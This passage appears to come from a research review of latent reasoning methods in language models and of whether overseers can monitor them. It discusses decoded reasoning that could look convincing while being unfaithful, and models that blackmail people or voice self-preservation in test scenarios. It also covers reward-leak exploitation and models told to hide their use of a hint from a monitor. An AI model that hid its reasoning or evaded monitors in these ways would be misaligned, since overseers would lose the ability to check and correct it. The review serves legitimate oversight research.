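The answer term rewards a correct final answer, and the format term rewards putting the codes and the answer between the right markers. For the process term, the frozen decoder translates the codes into text. A second frozen model, such as the original model before this training, then answers the question using the translation, and the process term is 1 if that answer is right. A correct, well-formed trajectory receives a total reward of 1.35 if its translation leads the second model to the right answer, and 1.10 if it doesn't. Despite its name, the process reward scores the whole translation rather than individual steps.

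The table compares DLR with written reasoning and with Render-of-Thought, which learns continuous vectors from similar pictures. All the models are from the Qwen3-VL family, and the figures are percentages.

| Test and model size | Written reasoning | Render-of-Thought | DLR before reinforcement learning | DLR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4 billion | 81.2 | 37.8 | 48.0 | 63.3 |
| GSM-Hard, 4 billion | 53.4 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 18.3 |
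| SVAMP, 4 billion | 84.3 | 72.7 | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| MATH-500, 2 billion | 29.2 | 24.0 | 29.4 | 34.0 |
| MATH-500, 4 billion | 55.8 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 44.6 |
| MATH-500, 8 billion | 69.4 | 37.8 | 39.8 | 54.0 |

DLR used 6.5 codes per GSM8K problem, compared with 127 tokens for written reasoning and 32 vectors for Render-of-Thought. On MATH-500, it used about 29 codes instead of roughly 300 tokens.

The written-reasoning models were not trained with reinforcement learning, so the fairest comparison is with DLR before its reinforcement learning stage. In that comparison, using the codes lowers accuracy by 33 points on GSM8K. On MATH-500 there is no loss with the smallest model, but accuracy falls by 20 points with the middle one and 30 with the largest. Chang and colleagues emphasise that DLR improves steadily with size, but written reasoning improves faster, so the gap in accuracy grows.

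The choice of one code among 10,000 carries at most 13.3 bits, so 6.5 codes carry at most about 86 bits. This limit may partly explain the poor result on GSM-Hard, where a single number such as 2,256,855 takes 21 bits. Accuracy stopped rising once the codebook reached 10,000 entries. Shortening the code sequences by about half lowered average accuracy over four arithmetic tests from 57.3% to 51.7%.

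DLR's lead over continuous methods is less certain than the table suggests. Chang and colleagues took the competing methods' scores from earlier papers, including the same low CODI score used in the Latent Thought Flow comparison. With a one-billion-parameter Llama, DLR scored 43.4% on GSM8K, below CODI's published 55.6%. DLR was trained on longer solutions written in full sentences, so the two results are not directly comparable, but they are no evidence that discrete codes are more accurate than the best continuous vectors.

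### Who checks the decoder

Chang and colleagues illustrate DLR's readability with six decoded solutions. Some contain errors that they consider inconsequential because the codes preserve the mathematics and drop the details. The solution to a problem about a man who runs 60-metre sprints has the right arithmetic but replaces metres with miles. The solution to a problem about overtime pay changes Eliza's name to Ethan but still reaches the correct answer of $460.

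Their example from GSM-Hard is harder to explain this way. A lemon tree costs $90 to plant and $3 a year to maintain, and produces 2,256,855 lemons a year, which sell for $1.50 each. The task is to find how many years will pass before the tree makes money. The decoded text multiplies the $90 planting cost by $1.50 to get $135, then multiplies that by 12. The model answers 1, which is correct but doesn't follow from those calculations. Chang and colleagues attribute the wrong numbers to noise in the reconstruction. The model may instead have ignored its codes and guessed. An overseer who has only the decoded text cannot tell which explanation is right.

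DLR's decoder, like FLaRe's, learned only to reproduce written solutions. Reinforcement learning then changes how the language model uses the codes, while the decoder stays fixed. Nothing in that stage checks whether a translation still describes how the model reached its answer. The process reward tests only whether its second model can answer correctly after reading the translation. That second model is also given the question, so it may solve an easy problem even if the translation is poor. Comparing its accuracy with and without the translation would show how much the translation contributes.

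Rewarding readable decodings could also teach the model to make them convincing without making them accurate. If two trajectories reach the right answer but only one decodes to a convincing solution, training favours that one, even if the model used a different method from the one described. Freezing the decoder prevents it from learning to make the model's reasoning look better than it is, but the model can still learn which codes decode to convincing text. The final answer can also depend on the question and on the activations at the code positions, so the model could calculate the answer without relying on the codes and use them only to produce a readable solution.

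There is no direct evidence that this happened. The process reward raised accuracy on GSM8K from 59.6% to 63.3%, which would be surprising if it had only improved the translations. But the reward also gives the model a second signal about which trajectories are good, so the accuracy gain does not prove that the translations are faithful.

Su and colleagues acknowledge that opaque codes may raise safety concerns, but say their decoder mitigates these concerns by turning the codes into readable text. Chang and colleagues accept that interpretability depends on the decoder's quality, but say the danger of a poorly trained decoder is less fluent text. Neither group addresses decoded text that is fluent but wrong. Researchers could check for this with the twin-question test used on FLaRe. If changing a number in the encoded solution changed the answer to match, the overseer would have more reason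 to trust the decoder.

### Codes without a translation

Even without a decoder, an overseer can collect statistics on codes. *Probing the Latent World* (2026), which studies video models, points out that researchers can test statistically whether clips that receive the same symbol are alike in some way. An overseer can test reasoning trajectories in the same way. Suppose 30% of the 400 logged trajectories that contain a certain code end in a wrong answer, compared with 10% of the rest. The overseer could flag trajectories that contain the code, or set its probability to zero, without knowing what it means. But the code might mean different things in different contexts, and after more training the model might express the same faulty step with another code.

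Abstract-CoT, from *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026), is the clearest example of a vocabulary without a translation. The method adds 64 new tokens to a language model and lets it produce a sequence of up to 128 of them before it responds. The tokens begin with random embeddings and no assigned meaning, and no decoder learns to translate them.

To make the tokens useful, the researchers first place a random sequence of them between a written solution and its answer. The model can attend to the solution while processing the new tokens, but only to the question and the new tokens while producing the answer, so any information from the solution must pass through those tokens. The researchers then train the model to produce its own sequences from the question alone. After three rounds of these two steps, reinforcement learning uses ordinary token probabilities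 to make sequences that lead to highly rated responses more probable. Without the warm-up rounds, reinforcement learning left Qwen3-8B at 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below the original model's 82.4%.

With the full method, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on MATH-500, compared with 92.6% for a model trained on written reasoning with supervised learning and reinforcement learning. It used an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the response, while the written version used 1,671. On GPQA's hardest subset, it scored 50.5% and the written version scored 51.5%. The unreadable vocabulary lowered scores by less than two points on these tests, far less than DLR's codes did.

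On the 2025 AIME, the Abstract-CoT model scored 24.4%, close to the 25.6% of the model trained on written reasoning. But it probably did much of its working on these hard problems in words. It used 3,438 tokens per problem, of which at most 128 could be abstract, so its response must have contained more than 3,300 tokens of ordinary text.

Shuffling the abstract tokens lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.6% to 82.8%, so their order matters to some extent. A few tokens also account for most of the use, as in human languages. Ramji and colleagues interpret both findings as evidence of a compositional language. But many processes that carry no meaning produce similar frequencies, and a model can depend on the order of its inputs without using anything like grammar.

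The sequence of tokens is also an incomplete record of the reasoning. Each of the 64 tokens carries at most 6 bits, but the answer can also draw on the activations at every token's position. Ramji and colleagues' bound on the information that reaches the answer is based on these activations. They report similar trends with vocabularies of 1 to 512 tokens. With a vocabulary of one, the sequence can vary only in length, so if their method works in that case, nearly all the benefit must come from the extra computation.

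Ramji and colleagues recommend their method for settings where people don't need to read the intermediate reasoning. They also suggest that the abstract tokens could give researchers a new way to monitor that reasoning. An overseer can already sample these sequences, compare their probabilities and train a scorer on them. But the scorer would have to learn from rollouts, because human labellers couldn't judge whether a step such as "C AE F" is sound.

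### Speaking only the important words

A hybrid model can write some of its reasoning in ordinary words and keep the rest in vectors, instead of inventing symbols. Zhou and colleagues built one called VITAL. They use a separate model to score the importance of every token in a written solution, then keep the top-scoring fifth of the tokens in each step and replace each run of other tokens with a single Coconut-style latent thought. A small extra network, the gate, learns to choose whether the model produces a word or a latent thought next.

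Reinforcement learning treats both the gate's decision and the choice of word as random draws. If the gate triggers a word with probability 0.7 and the model then picks "36" with probability 0.9, the step has probability 0.63. If the gate doesn't trigger a word, the step has probability 0.3, and the latent vector adds no further factor because the network computes it without a random draw. An overseer can therefore sample different words and different times to output them, but not different latent thoughts at the same point.

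With a one-billion-parameter Llama, VITAL solved 46.0% of GSM8K problems, compared with 49.4% for written reasoning and 33.2% for Coconut. It used about 11 steps, some of them words, while the written solutions used 28 tokens. When the researchers added noise to the hidden states, VITAL lost less accuracy than Coconut, which supports the argument that committing to a word removes small errors.

The spoken words were disproportionately numbers, with few of the function words that normally connect them. In the pen problem, an overseer might see "36" and "28" and guess the method. For a plan or an argument, isolated key words would reveal much less about how the model connected them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL may be less transparent than a full chain of thought, and recommend safety checks before high-stakes use.

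*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that search the web and run code. HybridAgent writes its tool calls in ordinary text and samples a special token to start reasoning in vectors. It returns to text when its vector is closest to the embedding of an end marker. Zou and colleagues prove that the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its sampled text tokens alone, so all variation between samples originates in the text. On a set of hard mathematics and science questions, the 14-billion-parameter version reached 76.7% coverage with 64 samples, compared with 66.7% for a text-only agent trained with GRPO.

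HybridAgent's training pushes each latent thought towards the embedding of the word it replaces, so an overseer can read the nearest word at each step. Feeding those nearest words back to the model in place of its vectors lowered accuracy on MATH500 only from 84.6% to 82.6% with eight billion parameters, and from 88.2% to 87.2% with 14 billion. Most of what the model needs from these vectors is therefore in the nearest words, and a developer could use the words themselves and lose one or two points of accuracy. During reinforcement learning, the agent moved a growing share of its reasoning into latent mode, although it was not rewarded for doing so. This left the overseer fewer sampled words to read or branch from.

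### ThinkRouter: words when the model is unsure

ThinkRouter, from Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *THINKROUTER*, switches between soft tokens and real words without any training. At each step, it looks at the probability of the most likely next word, p_max, and applies one rule:

- If p_max is below a threshold τ, it samples one word.
- Otherwise, it feeds in a soft token made from the most probable words.

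Suppose τ is 0.8. After "3 × 12 =", "36" has a probability of 0.90, so the model receives a soft token. If "3 ×" and "12 −" each have a probability near one half at the start of the pen problem, the model draws one of them.

Xu and colleagues chose this rule after noticing that, under plain soft thinking, runs with wrong answers usually had fewer uncertain steps than runs with right answers. They suspect that blending incompatible continuations adds noise, which later leads to unjustified confidence. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA's hardest subset. The ThinkRouter average for Qwen3-32B is recalculated because the one printed in the paper does not match its benchmark scores.

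| Model | Ordinary sampling | Plain soft thinking | Random switching | ThinkRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.7 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.1 | 74.3 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.9 | 81.0 | 81.7 | 84.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.0 | 70.1 | 79.5 | 83.9 |

ThinkRouter also shortened the output by 6 to 16% compared with ordinary sampling. Switching at random was more accurate than plain soft thinking for every model, so some of the gain comes from bringing back sampled words. Choosing when to switch based on confidence added another three to nine points.

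These gains are probably too large to expect elsewhere. Xu and colleagues used ten problems from each benchmark to choose τ, which left 20 in each AIME set, so each problem is worth five points. On two programming benchmarks, ThinkRouter beat ordinary sampling by one to two points on average. Plain soft thinking also did better in this study than in Wu and colleagues' earlier experiments, where it was less accurate than ordinary sampling on all three models.

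The rule puts random draws where they are most useful to an overseer, because the model samples a readable word when its next step is uncertain, and those are the steps where trajectories can diverge. At the other steps, the top word has at least τ of the weight, so a transcript of sampled words and top words leaves out little of the input. The sampled words also give each trajectory a probability. An existing process reward model could take such a transcript as input, although Xu and colleagues tested only accuracy and length.

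A system can also switch once per question. In *Fast Thinking for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) guide a model's quick answer with a few vectors, each a weighted mixture of the 512 entries in a codebook. The model never samples a code, so having a codebook does not by itself restore sampling. A separate component, GainRouter, estimates whether the quick answer is likely to fail and, if so, sends the question to a model that writes out long reasoning.

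On the AIME problems, quick answers alone were right 55.0% of the time. GainRouter raised accuracy to 73.3%, the same as long written reasoning for every question, while reducing the average output from 19,411 tokens to 12,797. An overseer would get a full chain of thought for the questions GainRouter classified as difficult. But GainRouter learned to predict which quick answers would be wrong, so it wasn't trained to call for written reasoning when a quick answer is likely to be correct but the reasoning behind it is objectionable.

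## Intervention experiments: whether latent thoughts carry the reasoning

Selecting among latent thoughts is a form of oversight only if the model's answer depends on them. Even if the model computes its answer directly from the question, the scorer could still look accurate, because the thoughts can contain clues about the question's difficulty or even its answer. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) describes this problem in models that reason about images. The part of the network that generates the answer can often still attend to the image directly, so it may not need the latent thoughts, however informative they are. Intervention experiments test whether a model uses its latent thoughts by changing them and checking whether the answer changes.

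### Ways to change a latent thought

The simplest intervention is to remove the thoughts. If the answer stays the same, the model did not need them for that question. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have failed only because its input had an unfamiliar format.

Swapping replaces the model's latent thoughts with those from another question. The input keeps its normal form, so a changed answer is probably due to the content of the thoughts. *CALR* (2026) classes swapping as a content intervention, along with giving every question the same fixed thoughts. It classes deletion and random vectors of the usual length as interface interventions, which disrupt the input. Blending the thoughts with noise, as Wang and colleagues did with Coconut, partly changes the content and partly disrupts the input.

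Removing latent thoughts shows whether the model needs them. To test whether the thoughts can determine the answer, experimenters use patching. They run the model on one question, insert activations saved from a second question, and measure how far the output moves towards the second question's answer.

### Answers that survive without latent thoughts

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama, using GSM8K-style arithmetic and two sets of logic problems, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. They stopped the models after zero to five of their six latent thoughts and recorded when the answer settled on the one given after all six. On the logic problems, the models almost never needed any latent thoughts, while models that write out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it. On arithmetic,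 the latent models needed some of their thoughts, but a smaller share than the other models needed of their written reasoning.

Coconut had nevertheless seemed to help on ProsQA, where the GPT-2 version scored 98.0% and a GPT-2 trained to answer immediately scored 76.0%. But only Coconut had trained on written solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore trained models that could each answer immediately, after written reasoning, or after latent thoughts. On the logic problems, their Coconut models were equally accurate whether they answered immediately or after latent thoughts, and the CODI models' scores differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. The benefit came from training rather than from the latent steps at test time.

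In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested swapping in models with seven or eight billion parameters, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. With Coconut training, Llama 3 scored 60.9% using its own latent thoughts and 61.0% using those from other questions. When it reasoned in words, swapping the text lowered its accuracy from 62.8% to 43.4%. Across four models, swapping changed 8 to 23% of answers that followed latent thoughts and 53 to 75% of those that followed written reasoning. However, the models may never have learned to rely on latent thoughts, because they learned latent reasoning on PrOntoQA, a task on which Dilgren and Wiegreffe found such thoughts unnecessary.

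### Recovering a written solution from the vectors

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for written solutions inside the latent thoughts on arithmetic problems, where the thoughts do matter. They converted each thought into scores over the vocabulary and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens. A search program then worked back from the final answer, checking that the numbers used in each step appeared before that step's result. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens in Coconut's latent thoughts included 30, 40 and 70, in that order, matching the three results in the written solution.

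When the search could also use numbers from the question, it found a complete correct solution for 93% of the right answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut and 65 to 71% of those from the other three models. It found one for only 24 to 36% of wrong answers. Solutions borrowed from other problems matched at most 8% of the time, so the search was not finding patterns in almost any set of numbers. Without the numbers from the question, the rate for right answers fell to 65% for the GPT-2 Coconut and 8 to 17% for the other models, whose vectors seldom contained the numbers used in each step.

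This search requires a known solution, so an overseer cannot use it on a new problem. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method, forward chaining, works without one. It treats the top number in each latent thought as the result of a step, lists calculations that could have produced it, and tests each one by changing a number in the question. In the pen problem, if a thought contains the result of 3 × 12, changing three boxes to four should change 36 to 48.

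They ran three such tests for each step on 460 suitable problems. They could assemble a verified solution for 93% of the GPT-2 Coconut's right answers when each step had to pass at least one test, and for 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower, so failing to find a verified solution could be a warning sign that an answer is wrong. The method worked much less well on the Llama version of Coconut, where rates were up to 49 points lower.

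Forward chaining gives good evidence that the latent vectors follow the calculation. But it changes the question rather than the thought, so the model might still reach the new answer without using the vectors. FLaRe's twin-question test checks for this by changing the thought and keeping the question the same. In that test, Coconut's answers seldom followed the inserted thought.

### The same patterns without latent reasoning

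Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* why readable vectors are not enough to establish that latent thoughts carry the reasoning. They compared Coconut and CODI with a control that uses filler tokens, like the one Hao and colleagues had used, and never feeds a vector back into the network.

Hao and colleagues interpreted Coconut's growing preference for useful nodes in a graph as a sign of parallel search, but the filler control showed the same pattern. On arithmetic, the control's filler positions decoded to correct intermediate results more often than CODI's latent thoughts did, yet the control solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI. An overseer who saw "36" in a latent thought would therefore not know whether the model had used that number to get its answer.

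Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts at test time. The figures are percentages of correct answers from GPT-2 models.

| Model | ProsQA, with thoughts | ProsQA, without | GSM8K, with thoughts | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, altered curriculum | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Filler tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |

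The results for standard Coconut and CODI agree with Dilgren and Wiegreffe's, but the size of Coconut's drop in arithmetic accuracy is misleading. Without its latent thoughts, Coconut scores 7.7%, less than half of what GPT-2 scores when trained to answer immediately, so removing the thoughts must also have disrupted the model. The altered version of Coconut did better on arithmetic without its thoughts. It may have gone back to writing out the steps, since its training kept mixing in other stages of the curriculum. Its score of 39.1% is close to the 41.9% of a GPT-2 that writes out its reasoning.

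For the patching test, Aswal and colleagues compared the model's output on a clean question with its output on a partner question that has a different answer. They then inserted activations from the clean run into the partner run and calculated

recovery = 1 − KL(clean ‖ patched) / KL(clean ‖ partner)

If patching reduces the divergence from the clean output from 2.0 nats to 0.5, the recovery is 0.75. On ProsQA, inserting the latent thoughts recovered almost nothing, while inserting the question's activations recovered a great deal. On arithmetic, inserting all the thoughts gave the strongest recovery in both Coconut and CODI, but inserting any single thought had little effect. An overseer who replaces one faulty thought may therefore not change the answer, even if the model relies on its thoughts as a whole.

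Latent thoughts can affect a model even when it doesn't need them. Aswal and colleagues found the directions in the latent vectors to which the model's training loss was most sensitive. On ProsQA, deleting those directions didn't change accuracy, but amplifying them by up to a hundred times changed Coconut's answers far more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. Such amplification is far outside normal operation, so the test shows more about what the vectors could do than about what they usually do.

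### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) applied several interventions to one model before and after reinforcement learning. The model, based on Qwen3-14B, first learned to play chess from about 12,000 positions with written explanations in five parts. A Coconut-style curriculum then replaced the first two parts with four latent thoughts, and reinforcement learning rewarded legal moves, with larger rewards for stronger ones. The share of legal moves on 100 test positions rose from 48% to 61%. Kshirsagar used a separate run for the interventions, in which the final model scored 58%.

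| What the four thought positions contained | Legal moves before reinforcement learning (%) | Legal moves after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48 | 58 |
| One average thought for every board | 48 | 58 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 48 | 60 |
| Nothing (positions removed) | 44 | 57 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 |

The improvement from reinforcement learning was just as large with random vectors as with the model's own thoughts. Kshirsagar concludes that the gain lies in the network's weights and does not depend on what the thoughts contain. Thoughts for different boards were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99 both before and after reinforcement learning. The average thought was therefore almost the same as the real one, so using random vectors is a stronger test than using the average.

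The study covers only one training run in one domain. The model still wrote the other three parts of its explanation in words before it moved. The model also chose the chess engine's preferred move only 9 to 10% of the time at every stage, so there may have been little good reasoning for the latent thoughts to carry.

The last row of the table matters for interpreting other experiments because this model collapsed when its thoughts were all zeros, an input it had never seen, even though it did not use their content. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern but drew the opposite conclusion. Its model, based on Qwen3-8B, switches between words and latent thoughts and scored 79.3% on MATH-500. The experiment used only problems that the model had solved using latent thoughts, so its accuracy on them started at 100%. Replacing the thoughts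 with zeros lowered accuracy to 33.3%, skipping the latent step lowered it to 81.0%, and substituting random vectors of the same length lowered it to 90.5%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the latent step performs computation specific to the problem. But about nine in ten answers survived when random vectors entirely replaced the original thoughts, which weakens that conclusion. The percentages are also consistent with a set of only 21 problems, which would mean that random vectors spoiled two answers and skipping the latent step spoiled four. The model also wrote about 1,700 tokens per problem, so most of its reasoning was probably in the text.

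### Resampling a written step

Researchers who study written reasoning can have the model itself produce the alternative step. In *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), the model continues a solution 100 times from just after a given sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second set, the researchers keep only the runs in which the new sentence has a different meaning, judged by a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. The importance of the original sentence is

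KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

Suppose 80% of runs reach the right answer after "3 × 12 = 36" and 40% do after a different first step. If we count answers only as right or wrong, the importance of "3 × 12 = 36" is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38 nats. It would be zero if the two percentages were equal.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions of hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or changed course mattered most. An older method, which forces the model to answer right after each sentence, ranked calculations highest. That method misses the value of a good plan that the model hasn't carried out yet. Stopping a latent model early to measure which thoughts matter has the same weakness, although it can still show that the model needs none of them.

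*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) compared resampling with direct editing in scenarios where models sometimes blackmail a person. Inserting handwritten sentences to discourage the blackmail, or sentences from other solutions, usually had little effect. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself generated at the same point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail.

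They also found that a model may bring back an idea after an experimenter removes it, so they resampled until the idea stayed away. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on the decision, while plans affected it more. An overseer who rejected trajectories only for alarming statements about survival could therefore miss the steps that led to the blackmail.

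### What a resampling test on latent thoughts needs

Like handwritten edits, swapped, random and zeroed latent thoughts are ones the model would not have produced at that point. These replacements may therefore have little effect, making real thoughts look less important than they are, or they may disrupt the model, making real thoughts look more important. A resampling test would instead keep the earlier thoughts fixed, sample several alternatives for the next one, let the model continue from each, and compare the answers.

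Resampling a latent thought requires a model that draws its thoughts from a learned distribution. Coconut and CODI don't do this, and adding dropout would only create alternatives that they don't produce in normal use. The experimenter must also be able to tell when two thoughts differ in meaning, and the distance between their vectors doesn't show this. The word lists of soft tokens might work better, and so might a decoder like FLaRe's, although FLaRe itself produces all eight of its vectors together and so has no separate steps to resample. As with text, the experimenter would have to check whether later thoughts restore the changed thought's original content.

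Nobody appears to have run the full test. *Latent Thought Credit* comes closest, but it compares complete trajectories rather than single steps, and uses the results for training. The 128 rollouts that You et al. ran from every latent thought could provide a rough version of the test. If the success rate rose from 30% after the third thought to 70% after the fourth, the fourth probably mattered.

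### Whether the training method is at fault

The way researchers trained these models may explain why their latent thoughts go unused. Coconut and CODI learn from short written solutions, and nothing in their training requires the answer to depend on the latent thoughts. If the network can learn to get from question to answer in a single pass, training does not push it to use them. Ouali and colleagues make this argument. They trained FLaRe to answer from its own generated thoughts, and it usually followed an inserted thought on problems it could solve.

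Small model size is a less convincing explanation. Zhang and colleagues' models had seven or eight billion parameters and Kshirsagar's had 14 billion, yet their answers depended little on the content of their latent thoughts. Both used Coconut-style training, so the training method and the task seem to matter more than size. GPT-2 is far smaller, but when trained with Coconut it does need its latent thoughts for arithmetic. A model can do without them only if it can solve the problem in a single pass, so harder tasks could force larger models to use them. An overseer therefore has to repeat the interventions for each model and kind of task before relying on a latent scorer.

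Better training might also make latent thoughts harder to read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that they may have recovered written solutions only because Coconut and CODI were trained on such solutions. A model that learned latent reasoning during pre-training might depend much more on its latent thoughts, and those thoughts might correspond much less closely to words.

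## Monitoring experiments: explicit, latent and looped reasoning compared

An overseer can learn something about a model's behaviour from a latent thought even if changing that thought would not change the answer. Several studies therefore measure monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect properties of a model's behaviour from the available observations. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* provides a baseline for written reasoning. In almost every setting it covers, monitors that read a model's chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. If monitors could learn as much from latent vectors, replacing written reasoning with latent reasoning would weaken oversight less.

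### Planted answers in four versions of one model

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama. One answers immediately, one writes out its steps, and two, CODI and SIM-CoT, use latent thoughts. SIM-CoT adds a decoder to CODI that learns to turn each latent thought back into a written step. The tasks were GSM8K and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

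The researchers added a hint to each question in the form of a correct guess from the user. A model counts as relying on the hint if it gives the hinted answer when the hint is present and a different answer when it is absent. The monitor receives only the run with the hint. Wrong hints would have made monitoring too easy, because the latent models seldom reach a randomly chosen wrong answer without a hint (less than 1% of the time on GSM8K), so that answer would almost prove that the model had followed the hint.

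At first, the latent models handled hints badly. CODI's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the question included the right answer. Ferreira and colleagues therefore fine-tuned all four versions to use hints and saved checkpoints during training that relied on hints to different degrees. By the end of training, CODI gave the hinted answer 94.5% of the time and still solved 54.4% of problems without a hint.

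The monitors had three levels of access. Some text monitors, which are language models fine-tuned as classifiers, read only the question and what the model wrote. The latent versions wrote only the answer. Other text monitors also read words recovered from the latent thoughts with either the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder. Probes took the activations at the answer's tokens as input.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC (the same measure as the AUC for Huginn's classifier), where 0.5 is chance. The researchers trained the monitors on GSM8K or ECQA and also tested them on unfamiliar questions from SVAMP and SIQA. The GSM8K and ECQA figures are calculated from the published SVAMP and SIQA scores and the published changes in score.

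| Model | Monitor's input | GSM8K | SVAMP | ECQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | Answer | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Immediate answer | Activations | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written steps | Steps and answer | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written steps | Activations | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| CODI | Answer | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
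| CODI | Activations | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Answer | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Logit-lens words and answer | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Decoded steps and answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Activations | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

### Why the task mattered

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was latent. In mathematics, written steps helped because a model that relied on a hint often gave an answer that contradicted them. In one solution, the model calculated 20 − 4 = 16 and 16/20 × 100 = 80, then gave the hinted answer, 60. An outcome reward model should accept this solution, because 60 is correct. The last calculated result differed from the answer in 79% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 4% of the others.

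On ECQA, a model can more easily write a plausible explanation for the hinted option. The written reasoning did not mention the chosen option in 26% of cases where the model relied on the hint and in 7% of the others. To test whether plausible explanations accounted for the monitor's weak performance, the researchers replaced the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from other questions, which forced a mismatch. The average AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

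Logit-lens words nearly closed the gap between latent and written reasoning on GSM8K but added nothing on ECQA. SIM-CoT's decoder helped less in mathematics, although its training was meant to make each latent thought correspond to a step. In one problem, James delivers 600 newspapers, with 198 going to District A, 209 to District C and the rest to District B. The model answered that 193 go to District B, but the decoder produced calculations such as "1980-198=1710" and "216/3=72", which do not lead to that answer. On ECQA, the decoder produced nearly the same uninformative phrase for every thought.

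These results seem to conflict with OpenAI's finding that written reasoning almost always helps a lot, but the models are very different. Ferreira and colleagues' model learned to write two or three short steps per question, whereas OpenAI tested frontier reasoning models and found that longer thinking tended to make them easier to monitor.

### Information already in the question

Probes on the model that answers immediately, with no intermediate reasoning, did as well as any, scoring 0.91 on GSM8K and 0.94 on ECQA. The probes' high scores therefore do not show that latent thoughts contain evidence of hint reliance.

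One possible explanation is how Ferreira and colleagues define hint reliance. Every hint is correct, so a model that almost always follows hints counts as relying on one whenever it would otherwise have got the question wrong. A monitor can then score well just by estimating how hard the question is for that model. The researchers also trained probes on the latent thoughts alone. On GSM8K, these probes mostly did better than monitors that read the thoughts through the logit lens. The thoughts therefore contain a useful signal, but it might also be a signal of difficulty.

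*When Depth Adds Nothing* (Fatima) reports an experiment in which probing a model's loops gave a monitor no information beyond what was in the input. A looped model with 2.3 million parameters was trained by reinforcement learning on a task where some inputs contained a leak it could exploit for reward. Probes scored a perfect 1.0 at every loop, but they also scored 1.0 on the model before reinforcement learning and on the input embeddings, which the network had not yet processed. A single yes-or-no feature recording whether the input contained a leak scored 0.99.

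Fatima recommends that every study of probes at different depths include an input-layer baseline. The result behind this recommendation comes from a very small model and applies to exploits that enter through the input. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, a monitor could not succeed by checking whether a hint was present, because every monitored run had one. A suitable baseline for that experiment would be a probe on the question alone, before the model starts to reason. If that probe scored 0.90, the latent thoughts would have added little.

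The results on unfamiliar questions also weaken the conclusion that the form of reasoning matters little. In mathematics, the latent models' probe scores fell by only 0.03 to 0.05. When probes trained on ECQA were tested on SIQA, however, CODI's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74, and SIM-CoT's fell from 0.78 to 0.53, barely above chance. The scores for the two non-latent models fell by 0.05 and 0.06. An overseer who trained a probe on one kind of question and used it on another would therefore have had more trouble with the latent models. All these figures come from one small base model that the researchers had taught to rely on hints.

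### Adding loops to a model that writes

Looped models still write a chain of thought. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Han Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested whether extra loops make that text less revealing. They ran the reasoning versions of both Ouro models with the usual four loops, then with six and eight.

The test had eight sets of questions, each with a cue. In five sets, the user guessed the correct answer, and in the other three, the prompt added a condition for the model to take into account. In stress tests, the researchers also told the model to hide its use of the cue, either by not mentioning it or by evading a monitor. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the cue.

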